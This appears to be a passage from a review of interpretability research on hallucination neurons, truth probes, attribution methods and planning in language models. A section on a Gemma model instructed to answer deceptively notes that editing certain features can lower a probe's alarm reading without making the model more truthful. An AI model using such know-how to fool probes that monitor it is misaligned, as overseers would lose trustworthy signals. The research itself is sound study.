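The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 70% to 84% on new trivia questions with equal numbers of true and false answers, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. It ranged from 66% to 76% on biomedical questions, without retraining. Results were less consistent on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist. The classifier for Llama-3.3-70B was right 97% of the time, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B was right only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

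Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often each model accepted a false premise, followed misleading text, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, or complied with a harmful request. These rates generally rose with the factor, though not steadily in every model. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons control "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety.

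That causal claim concerns a different output from the one the neurons predict. The experiment didn't measure whether scaling the neurons changed how often the model made up answers to ordinary questions. Gao and colleagues describe a comparison with random neurons for the classifier but not for the scaling, so disturbing other neurons just as strongly might have produced part of the same rise.

### Two attempts to change the error rate

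In April 2026, Vaddi and Vaddi tested the missing outcome in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*. They selected neurons separately for six tasks: trivia, identifying legal holdings, financial sentiment, school science, moral judgement and finding vulnerable code. They then scaled these neurons in three models on 200 new questions per task.

Zeroing the neurons raised the error rate by 0.0019, equivalent to about seven more wrong answers in 3,600. Tripling their activations lowered it by 0.0006. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons are "diagnostic markers" of hallucination and not "causal levers", at least in sets this small.

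This is a fairly precise null result for the average over six tasks. If the test compared the 18 combinations of model and task, its p-value of 0.316 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. But an effect on one task may barely change the average. If zeroing the neurons raised trivia errors by 2.4 points and had no effect on the other five tasks, the average would rise by only 0.4 points, which is inside that interval.

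In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues reported a drop in trivia accuracy of exactly that size. They altered nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B and seven in its medical version, using 500 questions and five random seeds.

| Model and questions | Unaltered | Selected neurons zeroed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
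| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues take these results to confirm that the selected neurons have a larger causal effect than random ones. Accuracy was 1.0 and 2.7 points lower with the selected neurons zeroed than in the random control. However, their significance tests compared this accuracy with that of the unaltered model, not the random control.

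A bigger problem is that if these neurons produced false answers, zeroing them should have raised accuracy, but it lowered accuracy in both models. Doubling them also lowered accuracy. Both changes seem to have mildly disturbed the models rather than controlled hallucination. Cavus and colleagues didn't check whether the models also got worse at unrelated tasks, but they consider that check the most important next step.

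Cavus and colleagues also found little evidence that these particular neurons are special. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the classifier had left out. When two neurons are nearly interchangeable, a classifier with an L1 penalty gains little by keeping both, and which one it keeps depends on small accidents in the data. When they refitted the classifier on resampled data, on average 45% to 69% of the neurons selected in either of two fits were selected in both. With a different penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked among the top neurons. No neuron was selected for all three of their question sets.

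The selected neurons therefore seem to be representatives of larger groups of similar neurons. This partly supports the view that they predict the later output without causing it, since any member of a group can predict it. But it also makes a null result from ablation weaker evidence for that view, because zeroing a few neurons leaves similar ones in place.

### Why the three studies disagree

Much of the disagreement could come from differences in what the studies measured. A model can accept false premises less often without getting better at trivia. Cavus and colleagues also scored every refusal as a wrong answer. If zeroing the neurons made the model refuse more often, it would have lost credit for correct guesses it no longer made and gained none for false answers it avoided. Its accuracy could then fall even though it made up fewer answers.

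The tasks may also matter, because five of the six in the April study had a fixed set of options, such as "positive", "negative" or "neutral" for a financial headline. Choosing the wrong option is an error but hardly a fabrication, and the model has little opportunity to decline to answer, so altering its tendency to go along with a question might have no visible effect.

The studies also selected different neurons. Gao and colleagues chose the strength of their penalty partly by how well the model answered trivia with the neurons suppressed, which favours sets that do little harm when suppressed. Cavus and colleagues fixed the penalty in advance and kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any that were more active on correct answers, and suppressing those could easily reduce accuracy.

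All three studies are consistent with the neurons having some influence on how readily a model goes along with a request and very little on whether its answer is right. But that doesn't explain why the neurons predicted false answers. Gao and colleagues trained their classifier on questions that the model always answered, so willingness to answer could not have separated the false answers from the true ones. A better test would scale the selected neurons and matched random ones by the same factors, then count correct, false and declined answers separately.

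### A truth probe in parts

A probe's direction may combine parts that affect the output with parts that only help the probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate the two kinds of part. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer deceptively when labeling factual statements "True" or "False". In layer 20, a probe direction from earlier work separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a random case of the kind it is meant to detect a higher score than a random case of the other kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

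The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. The probe's weight on feature i is w·dᵢ, where w is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the feature's direction. They ranked the features by the size of this weight, and separately by how strongly small changes in each feature affected the margin between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. By chance, we would expect fewer than one feature in both top 100s, so the rankings are related, but only weakly.

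Tiwari and colleagues then removed features by subtracting their contributions from the residual stream. Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Answers changed in 6% of cases when they removed features that only the probe weighted heavily, and in 1% when they removed random features. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features, partly because the researchers had chosen the probe-only features for their weight in the probe.

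A changed answer counted as meaningful only if the model still produced "True" or "False", in case the ablation had broken it. Every answer passed. This check rules out gibberish, but a model that no longer understood the statements and always answered "False" would also pass. Two other measurements are stronger evidence that the ablation didn't break the model. Removing the shared features took away only 5.7% of the residual stream's size, and next-token probabilities changed only modestly.

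In a test on 800 statements, however, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so it changed 12% of its "True" answers and 4% of its "False" ones. Its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as the loss of evidence for "True". The features may instead resemble unit C and push the model towards "True" by nearly the same amount on every statement. Replacing the features with their average values would help to distinguish these explanations.

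The gap between the shared and probe-only features also depends on the test. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, ablating the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and ablating the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

| How the features were chosen | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Probe weight combined with activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
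| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Probe weight alone | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Sensitivity of the output alone | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

These results show that the probe's weights alone are a poor guide to a feature's effect, because a feature can have a large weight but rarely be active. They don't show a general divide between features that affect the probe and features that affect the model, since the set of features that moved the probe's reading most also changed the most answers. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the output.

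Editing the probe-only features can substantially change a probe's reading while changing few of the model's answers. When a probe is used as an alarm, a lower reading after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the model has become more truthful, because the probe's accuracy was established on the unedited model. How often this happens is unknown, since the experiment covers one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one narrow task.

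### How good a warning is

A warning sign is well suited to medical questions, because a person can check the answers it flags. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained linear probes to detect false answers in four open models, using about 21,000 questions per model from four datasets. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. Probes on 500 random neurons from the same layer did almost as well.

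Altering the neurons had very little effect on the output. Changing selected neurons moved it by 0.012 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.0002 to 0.0096. Targeted changes had no significant advantage in any of the 16 comparisons of model and dataset, although some included fewer than 50 false answers, which may have been too few to detect an advantage.

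This seems to be a clear case of prediction without control, though much of the prediction may come from recognising which dataset a question comes from. Meditron, one of the medical models, gave false answers to 74% of questions from US medical licensing exams but to only 5% of automatically generated questions about research papers. A probe that could tell the two sources apart would score well even if it detected nothing about individual answers.

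A score that records only which dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA, another medical model, calculated from the counts that Vankadaru and colleagues report. Their probes reached 0.80 and 0.77. When they trained and tested probes on the licensing exam questions alone, the AUROC was only 0.58 and 0.59. Differences between the datasets could also explain why random neurons did so well, since many neurons probably reflect a question's subject and format. They would explain the failed interventions too, because changing a neuron that responds to the type of question need not change the answer.

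The evidence from the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B is better. Its probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 overall and between 0.79 and 0.97 within each dataset, compared with 0.67 for predictions based only on which dataset an example came from. A simpler warning based on the probability of the model's chosen token scored 0.76, so the internal signal adds some predictive information.

It is still a rough detector of false answers. About 208 of every 1,000 answers from this model were false. If the detector were set to catch 90% of them, it would flag about 450 answers, of which 187 would be false. If it were set to catch half, it would flag about 180, of which 104 would be false. That could be useful for choosing which answers to check with a person or a database, but nobody could safely assume that an unflagged answer was correct.

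### Warnings in new domains

A classifier that predicts errors is most useful on questions whose answers nobody has checked, and these may differ from the questions it was trained on. In the April study, neuron-based classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the task they were trained on and 0.563 on the other five. Some did worse than chance. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements, which means it usually gave correct answers higher error scores than wrong ones. A classifier that flags wrong answers in one domain and correct answers in another is worse than no classifier, though the 0.21 figure comes from only 66 answers.

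*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) also reports that the performance of both simple probes and more elaborate detectors fell to near chance outside their training data. This suggests that they had learned features of a particular task or dataset.

Transfer works better between similar tasks. Cavus and colleagues trained classifiers on three sets of open-ended factual questions and tested each on the other two. All six AUROCs were between 0.63 and 0.87. But the biomedical classifier did no better than guessing when they used it to sort the other two sets into true and false answers. Its cut-off was in the wrong place, although it still ranked false answers above true ones more often than not. Setting a new cut-off would require checked answers from the new domain.

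These failures may not be due to the lack of a causal role, because even a unit that produces errors might not predict them everywhere. The nearest evidence comes from Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for academic references and looked for neurons that predicted errors in each part of a reference: title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier). They then altered those neurons and checked the new references.

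Multiplying the title neurons by four reduced the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%, but it also reduced correct author lists from 17.5% to zero. This suggests widespread damage, so zeroing neurons is more informative. Correct titles rose by 6.5 percentage points and correct author lists by 6.2 when Chen and colleagues zeroed the neurons for those parts, while correct venues fell by 6.1. Each condition had only about 100 references, so each change amounts to six or seven references. Zeroing random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, a surprisingly large effect for so few neurons, which suggests the measurements may be noisy. The neurons for titles and authors may contribute to errors, but the evidence is weak.

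Even so, the probes didn't transfer from one part of a reference to another. Probes for errors in one part had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on that part but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. Chen and colleagues built these probes from the model's hidden states, not from the neurons they altered, so this isn't a direct test of whether causal predictors transfer. But it provides no evidence that predictions generalize better where some causal influence has been found.

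The toy network shows why a causal role can't guarantee transfer. If a new domain sets C to −1, the output becomes −x, and A and B both predict the wrong answer every time. A still helps cause the output, but the rest of the network uses it differently.

Transfer depends on whether errors arise in the same way in the new domain and whether the unit still tracks the process that produces them. A by-product of that process can track it as well as a cause can, but a unit that only tracks which dataset an input came from cannot. A unit that causes one kind of error can also stay inactive when a different process produces the error. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes a likely example, in which misleading associations in the training data lead to confident, consistent errors that standard detectors, including internal probes, miss.

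A causal experiment can still help someone who relies on a warning sign, because it may show what the warning depends on. A researcher who knows that A acts through C can check C before trusting A in a new domain. A researcher who has only a record of A's past predictions would have no particular reason to look at C. It remains unclear whether this advantage matters in real models, because the hallucination studies don't test whether predictors that pass an ablation test transfer better than equally accurate ones that fail it.

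## Whether gradient and logit attribution can stand in for ablation

Ablation and activation patching both require a separate run of the model for every unit on every prompt. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token position. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects of all the units and intervene only on those with the largest estimates, or on none.

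### What each method computes

Gradient attribution assumes that the margin changes in a straight line as a unit's activation changes. The estimated effect of setting unit u to v is then

m(x) − m(x | u ← v) ≈ (u(x) − v) · ∂m/∂u.

The gradient ∂m/∂u is the rate at which the margin m changes for very small changes in u. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, gives the gradient for every unit. The replacement value v is 0 for zero ablation. For attribution patching, v is the unit's value on a second prompt, so the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are.

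In the toy network, whose output is A × C, the gradient estimates for zeroing single units are exact: x for A, 0 for B and x for C. C's score is therefore as misleading as C's ablation. The estimates for A and C sum to 2x, but removing both units changes the output by only x. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attention, which multiplies queries by keys. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes all 180, but the gradient predicts a loss of 360 because it counts the input once through the query and again through the key.

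Direct logit attribution needs no gradient. Suppose a unit adds u·w to the residual stream, and the model scores tokens a and b by comparing the final vector with the vectors U_a and U_b. The unit's direct contribution to the margin is

u · w·(U_a − U_b) / σ,

where σ is the scale by which the final normalisation step divides the residual stream. This covers only the unit's immediate push on the scores, and ignores whatever later layers do with its output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found attention heads in a four-layer model that consistently erase what earlier heads have written. An earlier head can then have a large direct contribution on paper, most of which never reaches the output.

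Kramár and colleagues point out that a unit at any position before the last has no direct effect on the prediction. Direct logit attribution would therefore always give a unit a score of zero for a later token that it affects through stored keys and values. Gradients can follow this path if the text is held fixed, but they can't follow effects that pass through generated text, because choosing a token is a discrete step.

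### Flat regions and cancelling paths

The straight-line assumption fails when a unit's effect levels off. Suppose the output is the smaller of 1 and a, and a is 3. A slight change in a doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and so is the estimated effect of ablation. But setting a to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The estimate can also be too large. If a is 0.9 and a patch raises it to 3, the estimated rise in the output is 2.1, but the actual rise is only 0.1.

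Smooth functions have the same problem. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), removing an input changes the output by 0.993, while the gradient estimate is 0.034. The usual remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the old value and the new one. As a goes from 3 to 0, the gradient is 0 for the first two-thirds of the way and 1 for the last third. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives the correct effect of 1. This requires an additional backward pass for every point on the path.

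In transformers, Kramár and colleagues traced many of the worst underestimates to attention. Attention converts scores into weights that add up to 1, and when one position has nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores barely change the weights. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α), or roughly 7 for a weight of 0.001. Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows.

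AtP\* also deals with cancellation between a unit's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a unit raises the margin by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −10 instead of −9, the estimate for the whole unit is zero. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 10, so the unit no longer disappears from the ranking. Researchers can use the average to find units to examine, but it isn't a good estimate of the true effect.

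Kramár and colleagues meant these estimates for choosing which units to patch. They measure the true effects of the highest-ranked units by patching them, which exposes any overestimates. To look for underestimates, they patch random subsets of the remaining units and calculate how large an effect could have been missed. They tested how well AtP\* ranked units in Pythia models, but not how closely its estimates matched the size of the true effects.

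### What has improved on AtP\*

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that passes the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules. For an activation function, the rule uses the ratio of output to input instead of the local slope. In the flat example this ratio is 1/3, which gives the right answer for ablating *a*. It would give the wrong answer for lowering *a* from 3 to 2, because that change has no effect.

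On the indirect object identification task, in which Mary gives something to John, attribution patching's estimates for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.006 with the exact effects, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. RelP also did better across a range of other models. But these results cover only one task, and the largest gains were for whole MLP outputs and the residual stream. Kramár and colleagues had already suggested using patching to compute the exact effects of such large units, since there are few of them.

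Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, asked where the errors come from. If δ is the planned change in activation, the largest part of the error is usually

½ δᵀHδ,

where H describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. They found that this curvature comes mainly from the rest of the network. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched unit's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it, so corrections based on the unit alone don't work.

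Adding this term improved most estimates. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The multi-step version divides the change into five parts and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
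| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The estimates for facts remained poor after every correction, even though they should converge on the exact effect as the steps get smaller. In Gemma-2-2B, five corrected steps and ten steps of integrated gradients both left an error of about 41% on facts, so step size doesn't seem to be the cause. The estimates and the exact measurements may differ in some other respect.

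Zhang and Wang suggest correcting the attribution estimates only for components whose estimated error is large compared with their estimated effect. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Their reliability score flagged this head, and the correction moved it up to 12th. But correcting a head's estimate takes one forward pass and two backward passes, while patching the head exactly takes only one forward pass, so exact patching seems simpler for a flagged head.

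Their later paper with a third researcher, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), found that attribution errors on a single prompt often have the same sign, and that a component's error tends to recur on other prompts for the same task. Zhang and colleagues patched a sample of neurons in Gemma-2-9B and adjusted the estimates for the unpatched neurons by the sample's median error. This left 17% to 26% less error than spending the same time patching the neurons with the largest estimates. Using errors learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects on a factual task by 75% to 79%. They caution that accurate estimates for separate components don't guarantee that the components work together as a circuit.

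Some newer methods estimate something other than the effect of ablating one unit. Suppose attention divides its weight equally between two positions that hold the same information. Lowering either attention score alone moves weight to the other position, so the gradient and the true effect are both zero. The output changes only when both scores are lowered. Edin and colleagues modify the backward pass to approximate the effect of removing both. Zhang and Wang found that this method predicted single-component effects significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, as one might expect, since it was built to estimate joint effects.

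Good performance in one model is also weak evidence of good performance in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in one model and 0.089, indistinguishable from zero, in the other, and the estimates alone would not have revealed this difference.

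### Neurons that act through the final normalisation

Direct logit attribution can be close to zero for a neuron that affects the model's output. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, which sit in the last layer and have unusually large outgoing weights but hardly favour any token over another. Training normally penalises large weights, so these would probably have shrunk if they had no effect.

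In GPT-2 small, the final step converts a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in that vector space have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. They still make the residual stream larger, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number, and the differences between logits shrink. The model becomes less confident but usually keeps the same top token.

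Suppose the margin between two tokens is 6 before normalisation and the scale is 2, so the final margin is 3. If those are the only two tokens, the first has a probability of about 95%. An entropy neuron that raises the scale to 3 reduces the margin to 2 and the probability to about 88%. The neuron's direct contribution to the margin is zero, because it adds nothing to either token's score.

Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activations on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the normalisation scale allowed to change and once with it fixed at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the effect on the loss was about the same either way. For six entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed much of the effect, and for some of them nearly all of it. They also found entropy neurons in models from several other families, including Llama 2 7B.

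A gradient that passes through the normalisation can detect this effect. RelP should attribute almost no effect to these neurons, because it treats the normalisation scale as a constant and so removes the only path through which they act. The same rule makes RelP more accurate elsewhere. A researcher who ablated the neurons but only counted changed answers would probably overlook them too.

### An audit of importance scores

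In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested whether different scores could identify the parts a model can best do without. Their units were rows of weight matrices, each of which produces one number in an attention component or MLP. They ranked all the rows in five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, set the lowest- or highest-ranked share to zero, and measured how well the model still predicted Wikipedia text.

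The simpler scores used the size of a row's weights, the average size of its output, or its weights multiplied by the typical size of their inputs (a method called Wanda). The attribution scores came from integrated gradients, LRP, and a combination of their two rankings. The table shows the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of rows set to zero. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The last column shows how closely rankings based on 8 text samples matched those based on 128.

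| Score | Lowest-ranked rows removed | Highest-ranked rows removed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.994 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.9998 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 0.965 |
| LRP | 830.4 | 8,320,000 | 0.913 |
| Both combined | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 0.945 |

In all five models, removing the rows ranked lowest by attribution did far less damage than removing those ranked lowest by weights or activations. The two scores in the table with the most reproducible rankings were the worst at finding rows to remove.

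The middle column is less informative because all the models in it do much worse than guessing, and it hardly matters by how much. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so guessing evenly among them would give a perplexity of about 128,000. The first column also needs some caution. Even with the best ranking in the table, average accuracy on eight question-answering and language tasks was 39%, against about 28% for models reduced to guessing, so the model clearly needed many of these rows even though they were less important than others.

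A control also suggests that much of the advantage came from choosing the right layers. Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as the attribution methods had, but picked the rows at random. With the layer counts from integrated gradients, perplexity rose to 1,301, compared with 97.8 for the rows the method had chosen. With the counts from LRP, it was 459, better than the 830.4 for the rows LRP had chosen. Integrated gradients evidently identified dispensable rows within layers, while LRP in this test may have identified little more than dispensable layers.

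This is evidence about rankings and large groups of rows. Removing 30% of a model's rows can't confirm the score of any one row, and Eswar and colleagues don't claim that the highly ranked rows are necessary.

### Estimating first and intervening afterwards

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, combine the two kinds of method. They wanted to know how few MLP neurons Llama-3.1-8B needs to make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They ranked the neurons by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences and kept only the highest-ranked ones. Then, on 40 new pairs, they set all the others to their averages and measured

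(margin with only the circuit − margin with everything ablated) / (normal margin − margin with everything ablated).

A ratio of 1 means that the selected neurons preserve the whole margin. Arora and colleagues also ran the opposite test, ablating only the selected neurons, which should bring the ratio close to 0. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Integrated gradients needed more neurons, and ten backward passes instead of one.

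RelP's approximations do little to weaken the conclusion here because Arora and colleagues used them only to choose the neurons. They ran both tests on the original model, with its normal attention and normalisation. If RelP's selection had left out important neurons, the first test would probably have given a low value. However, both tests treat the 200 neurons as a group, so some of them could be unnecessary.

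They then examined smaller groups on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". Attribution identified 257 neurons for this question. They chose 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups by their automatically generated descriptions, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the groups, this changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, produced the capitals of other states. The "state" group had also scored highly, but altering it did not change the top answer.

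The interventions therefore ruled out a simple interpretation of one of the six groups, which attribution alone would not have done. But multiplying an activation by −4 takes it far outside its normal range, so the result is weaker evidence that the answer normally depends on these neurons, as with Antverg and Belinkov's large shifts.

### When an estimate is enough

Gradient or logit attribution can replace ablation for ranking many small units when a few ranking errors do no harm, as in a first search for a circuit. Either can also replace ablation for estimating average effects over many prompts, if ablations on a sample from the same model and task have shown that its errors are small. Direct logit attribution is nearly exact for a last-layer neuron's effect on the margin, provided that removing the neuron hardly changes the normalisation scale.

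Researchers making a claim about a particular unit should use attribution only to select candidates for ablation. A high score is easy to check with one intervention per prompt. A score near zero is riskier because researchers rarely follow it up, and saturation, cancelling paths or normalisation can give a unit that matters a score near zero. Showing that a predictive unit has no effect on the output therefore requires ablating it, even if its attribution is zero. Effects on generated text also have to be tested by ablation, because gradients don't pass through the discrete choice of each token.

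## Whether representations of future words bring those words about

While a model writes a line of verse, researchers can use its activations to predict the rhyming word several tokens before it appears. At first, researchers showed only that later words were predictable. More recently, they have also removed, swapped and amplified the activations that predict these words. The results differ between models, and sometimes between neighbouring positions in the same prompt.

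### Reading later words from earlier activations

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) examines how much a single activation reveals about the tokens after the next one in GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The activation at "in" has to help produce "New", but it may also contain information about "York".

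To find out, they copied the activation into a run on an artificial prompt, which they had trained to draw out information the activation held about later tokens. They then supplied "New" and recorded what the model predicted after it. At the best layers, the prediction matched GPT-J's original one in more than 48% of cases. Some of this accuracy comes from the supplied token, since guessing each token from the previous one alone was right 20.1% of the time. Accuracy was 95% where the model was at least 90% sure of its next token, but 26% where it was less than 30% sure. Much of what can be read from the activation about later tokens may therefore concern text that is almost fixed, such as the rest of a name.

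This experiment shows that the activation contains information about later tokens, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information in the original run. The activation did change the model's output, but only with a prompt that was unrelated to the original text and had been trained to make the model as responsive as possible to the activation.

A model can hold information about words it never writes. *Internal Planning in Language Models* measured how much information a model's activations share with later parts of a run, and found traces of correct continuations that the model did not produce. How far ahead the shared information reached depended on the task. The paper doesn't treat the amount of shared information as a direct measure of planning.

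*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* examined training to test whether models prepare information for later tokens. In its myopic training, errors on later tokens don't adjust the computation at earlier positions, so the model has no incentive to pre-cache, which means computing information at one position only because it will help at later ones. The myopia gap, the difference in performance between a normal model and a myopic one, estimates how much the normal model gains from preparing for later tokens. On ordinary text the gap was small in models the size of GPT-2, which suggests that most of the information they use for later tokens is breadcrumbs, or information computed for the current prediction that also helps with later ones. The gap was larger in bigger models.

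A model with a small gap may still use activations that predict later words, since breadcrumbs can also be necessary for producing those words. The gap is measured for the whole model, so it can't show which activations matter.

### Two definitions of planning

In this literature, planning means more than holding information about a later word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the task requires no planning. They set two conditions for a representation of a later word:

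- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word, at least two tokens ahead.
- Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to produce earlier wording that suits the word.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and ablating that representation might stop the model from writing "Austin". This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called.

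Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a similar idea to test sparse-autoencoder features. To pass, a feature must meet two conditions. First, feeding its direction straight into the output layer must place a later word among the highest-scoring tokens. Second, subtracting a multiple of that direction must remove the later word and change both the next token and at least one token leading up to the later word. If a feature matters only immediately before the word appears, they call the process improvisation.

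The two definitions treat disruption differently. An edit that derails the text will usually change the next few words and remove the original ending, which satisfies the second part of Nainani and colleagues' test. They exclude edits that produce nonsense, but an edit that derails the text and leaves it fluent would still count. Hanna and Ameisen require wording that fits a particular later word, which is harder to produce by accident and harder to measure.

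In one coding example, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, had to sort pairs by their second element, which it did with an expression ending in "x[1]". A feature promoting "1" was already active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this expression. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appeared. They conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was planning to write "1". But closing the bracket left no place for "1", so the feature might affect only the comma. Restoring the comma by hand and checking whether "1" still follows would distinguish the two explanations.

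The test covered 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves. It found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and the other 36 received neither label. On a formula for tetrahedral numbers, the base version had features for the correct later token, "2", but also for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made the model write the correct formula. This result is hard to explain as general disruption, which would be unlikely to correct an answer, but it is a single case.

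### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known causal evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers split the model's activations into sparse features and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line.

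They then suppressed the features for "rabbit", and the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead. When they suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, the final word changed only if they made the edit at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The new line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases, and the earlier wording often changed to suit it. In a poem about rain, the line became "And all the world is wet and green".

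These results meet both conditions, since the edits changed the final word and the words leading up to it. However, the injections and suppressions support different claims. In the rain poem, the injection was strong enough to override the rhyme, since the first line ended in "fall", which doesn't rhyme with "green". This shows that the feature can determine the ending. The evidence that Haiku normally depends on such features comes from suppression, which Anthropic demonstrated on examples but did not report a comparable success rate for over many poems. Suppression also usually meant pushing a feature below zero, which goes further than removing it.

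The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their decomposition may have missed these features in the other poems, or Haiku may not always choose a rhyme in advance.

Other models can complete the same couplet by a different process. Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Nainani and colleagues found no features that passed their test at any point in the line. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where they seemed to combine the sound of "grab it" with the sense of compulsion in "had to". Ending a line with a rhyme is therefore not enough to show that a model planned the rhyme several words ahead.

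### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

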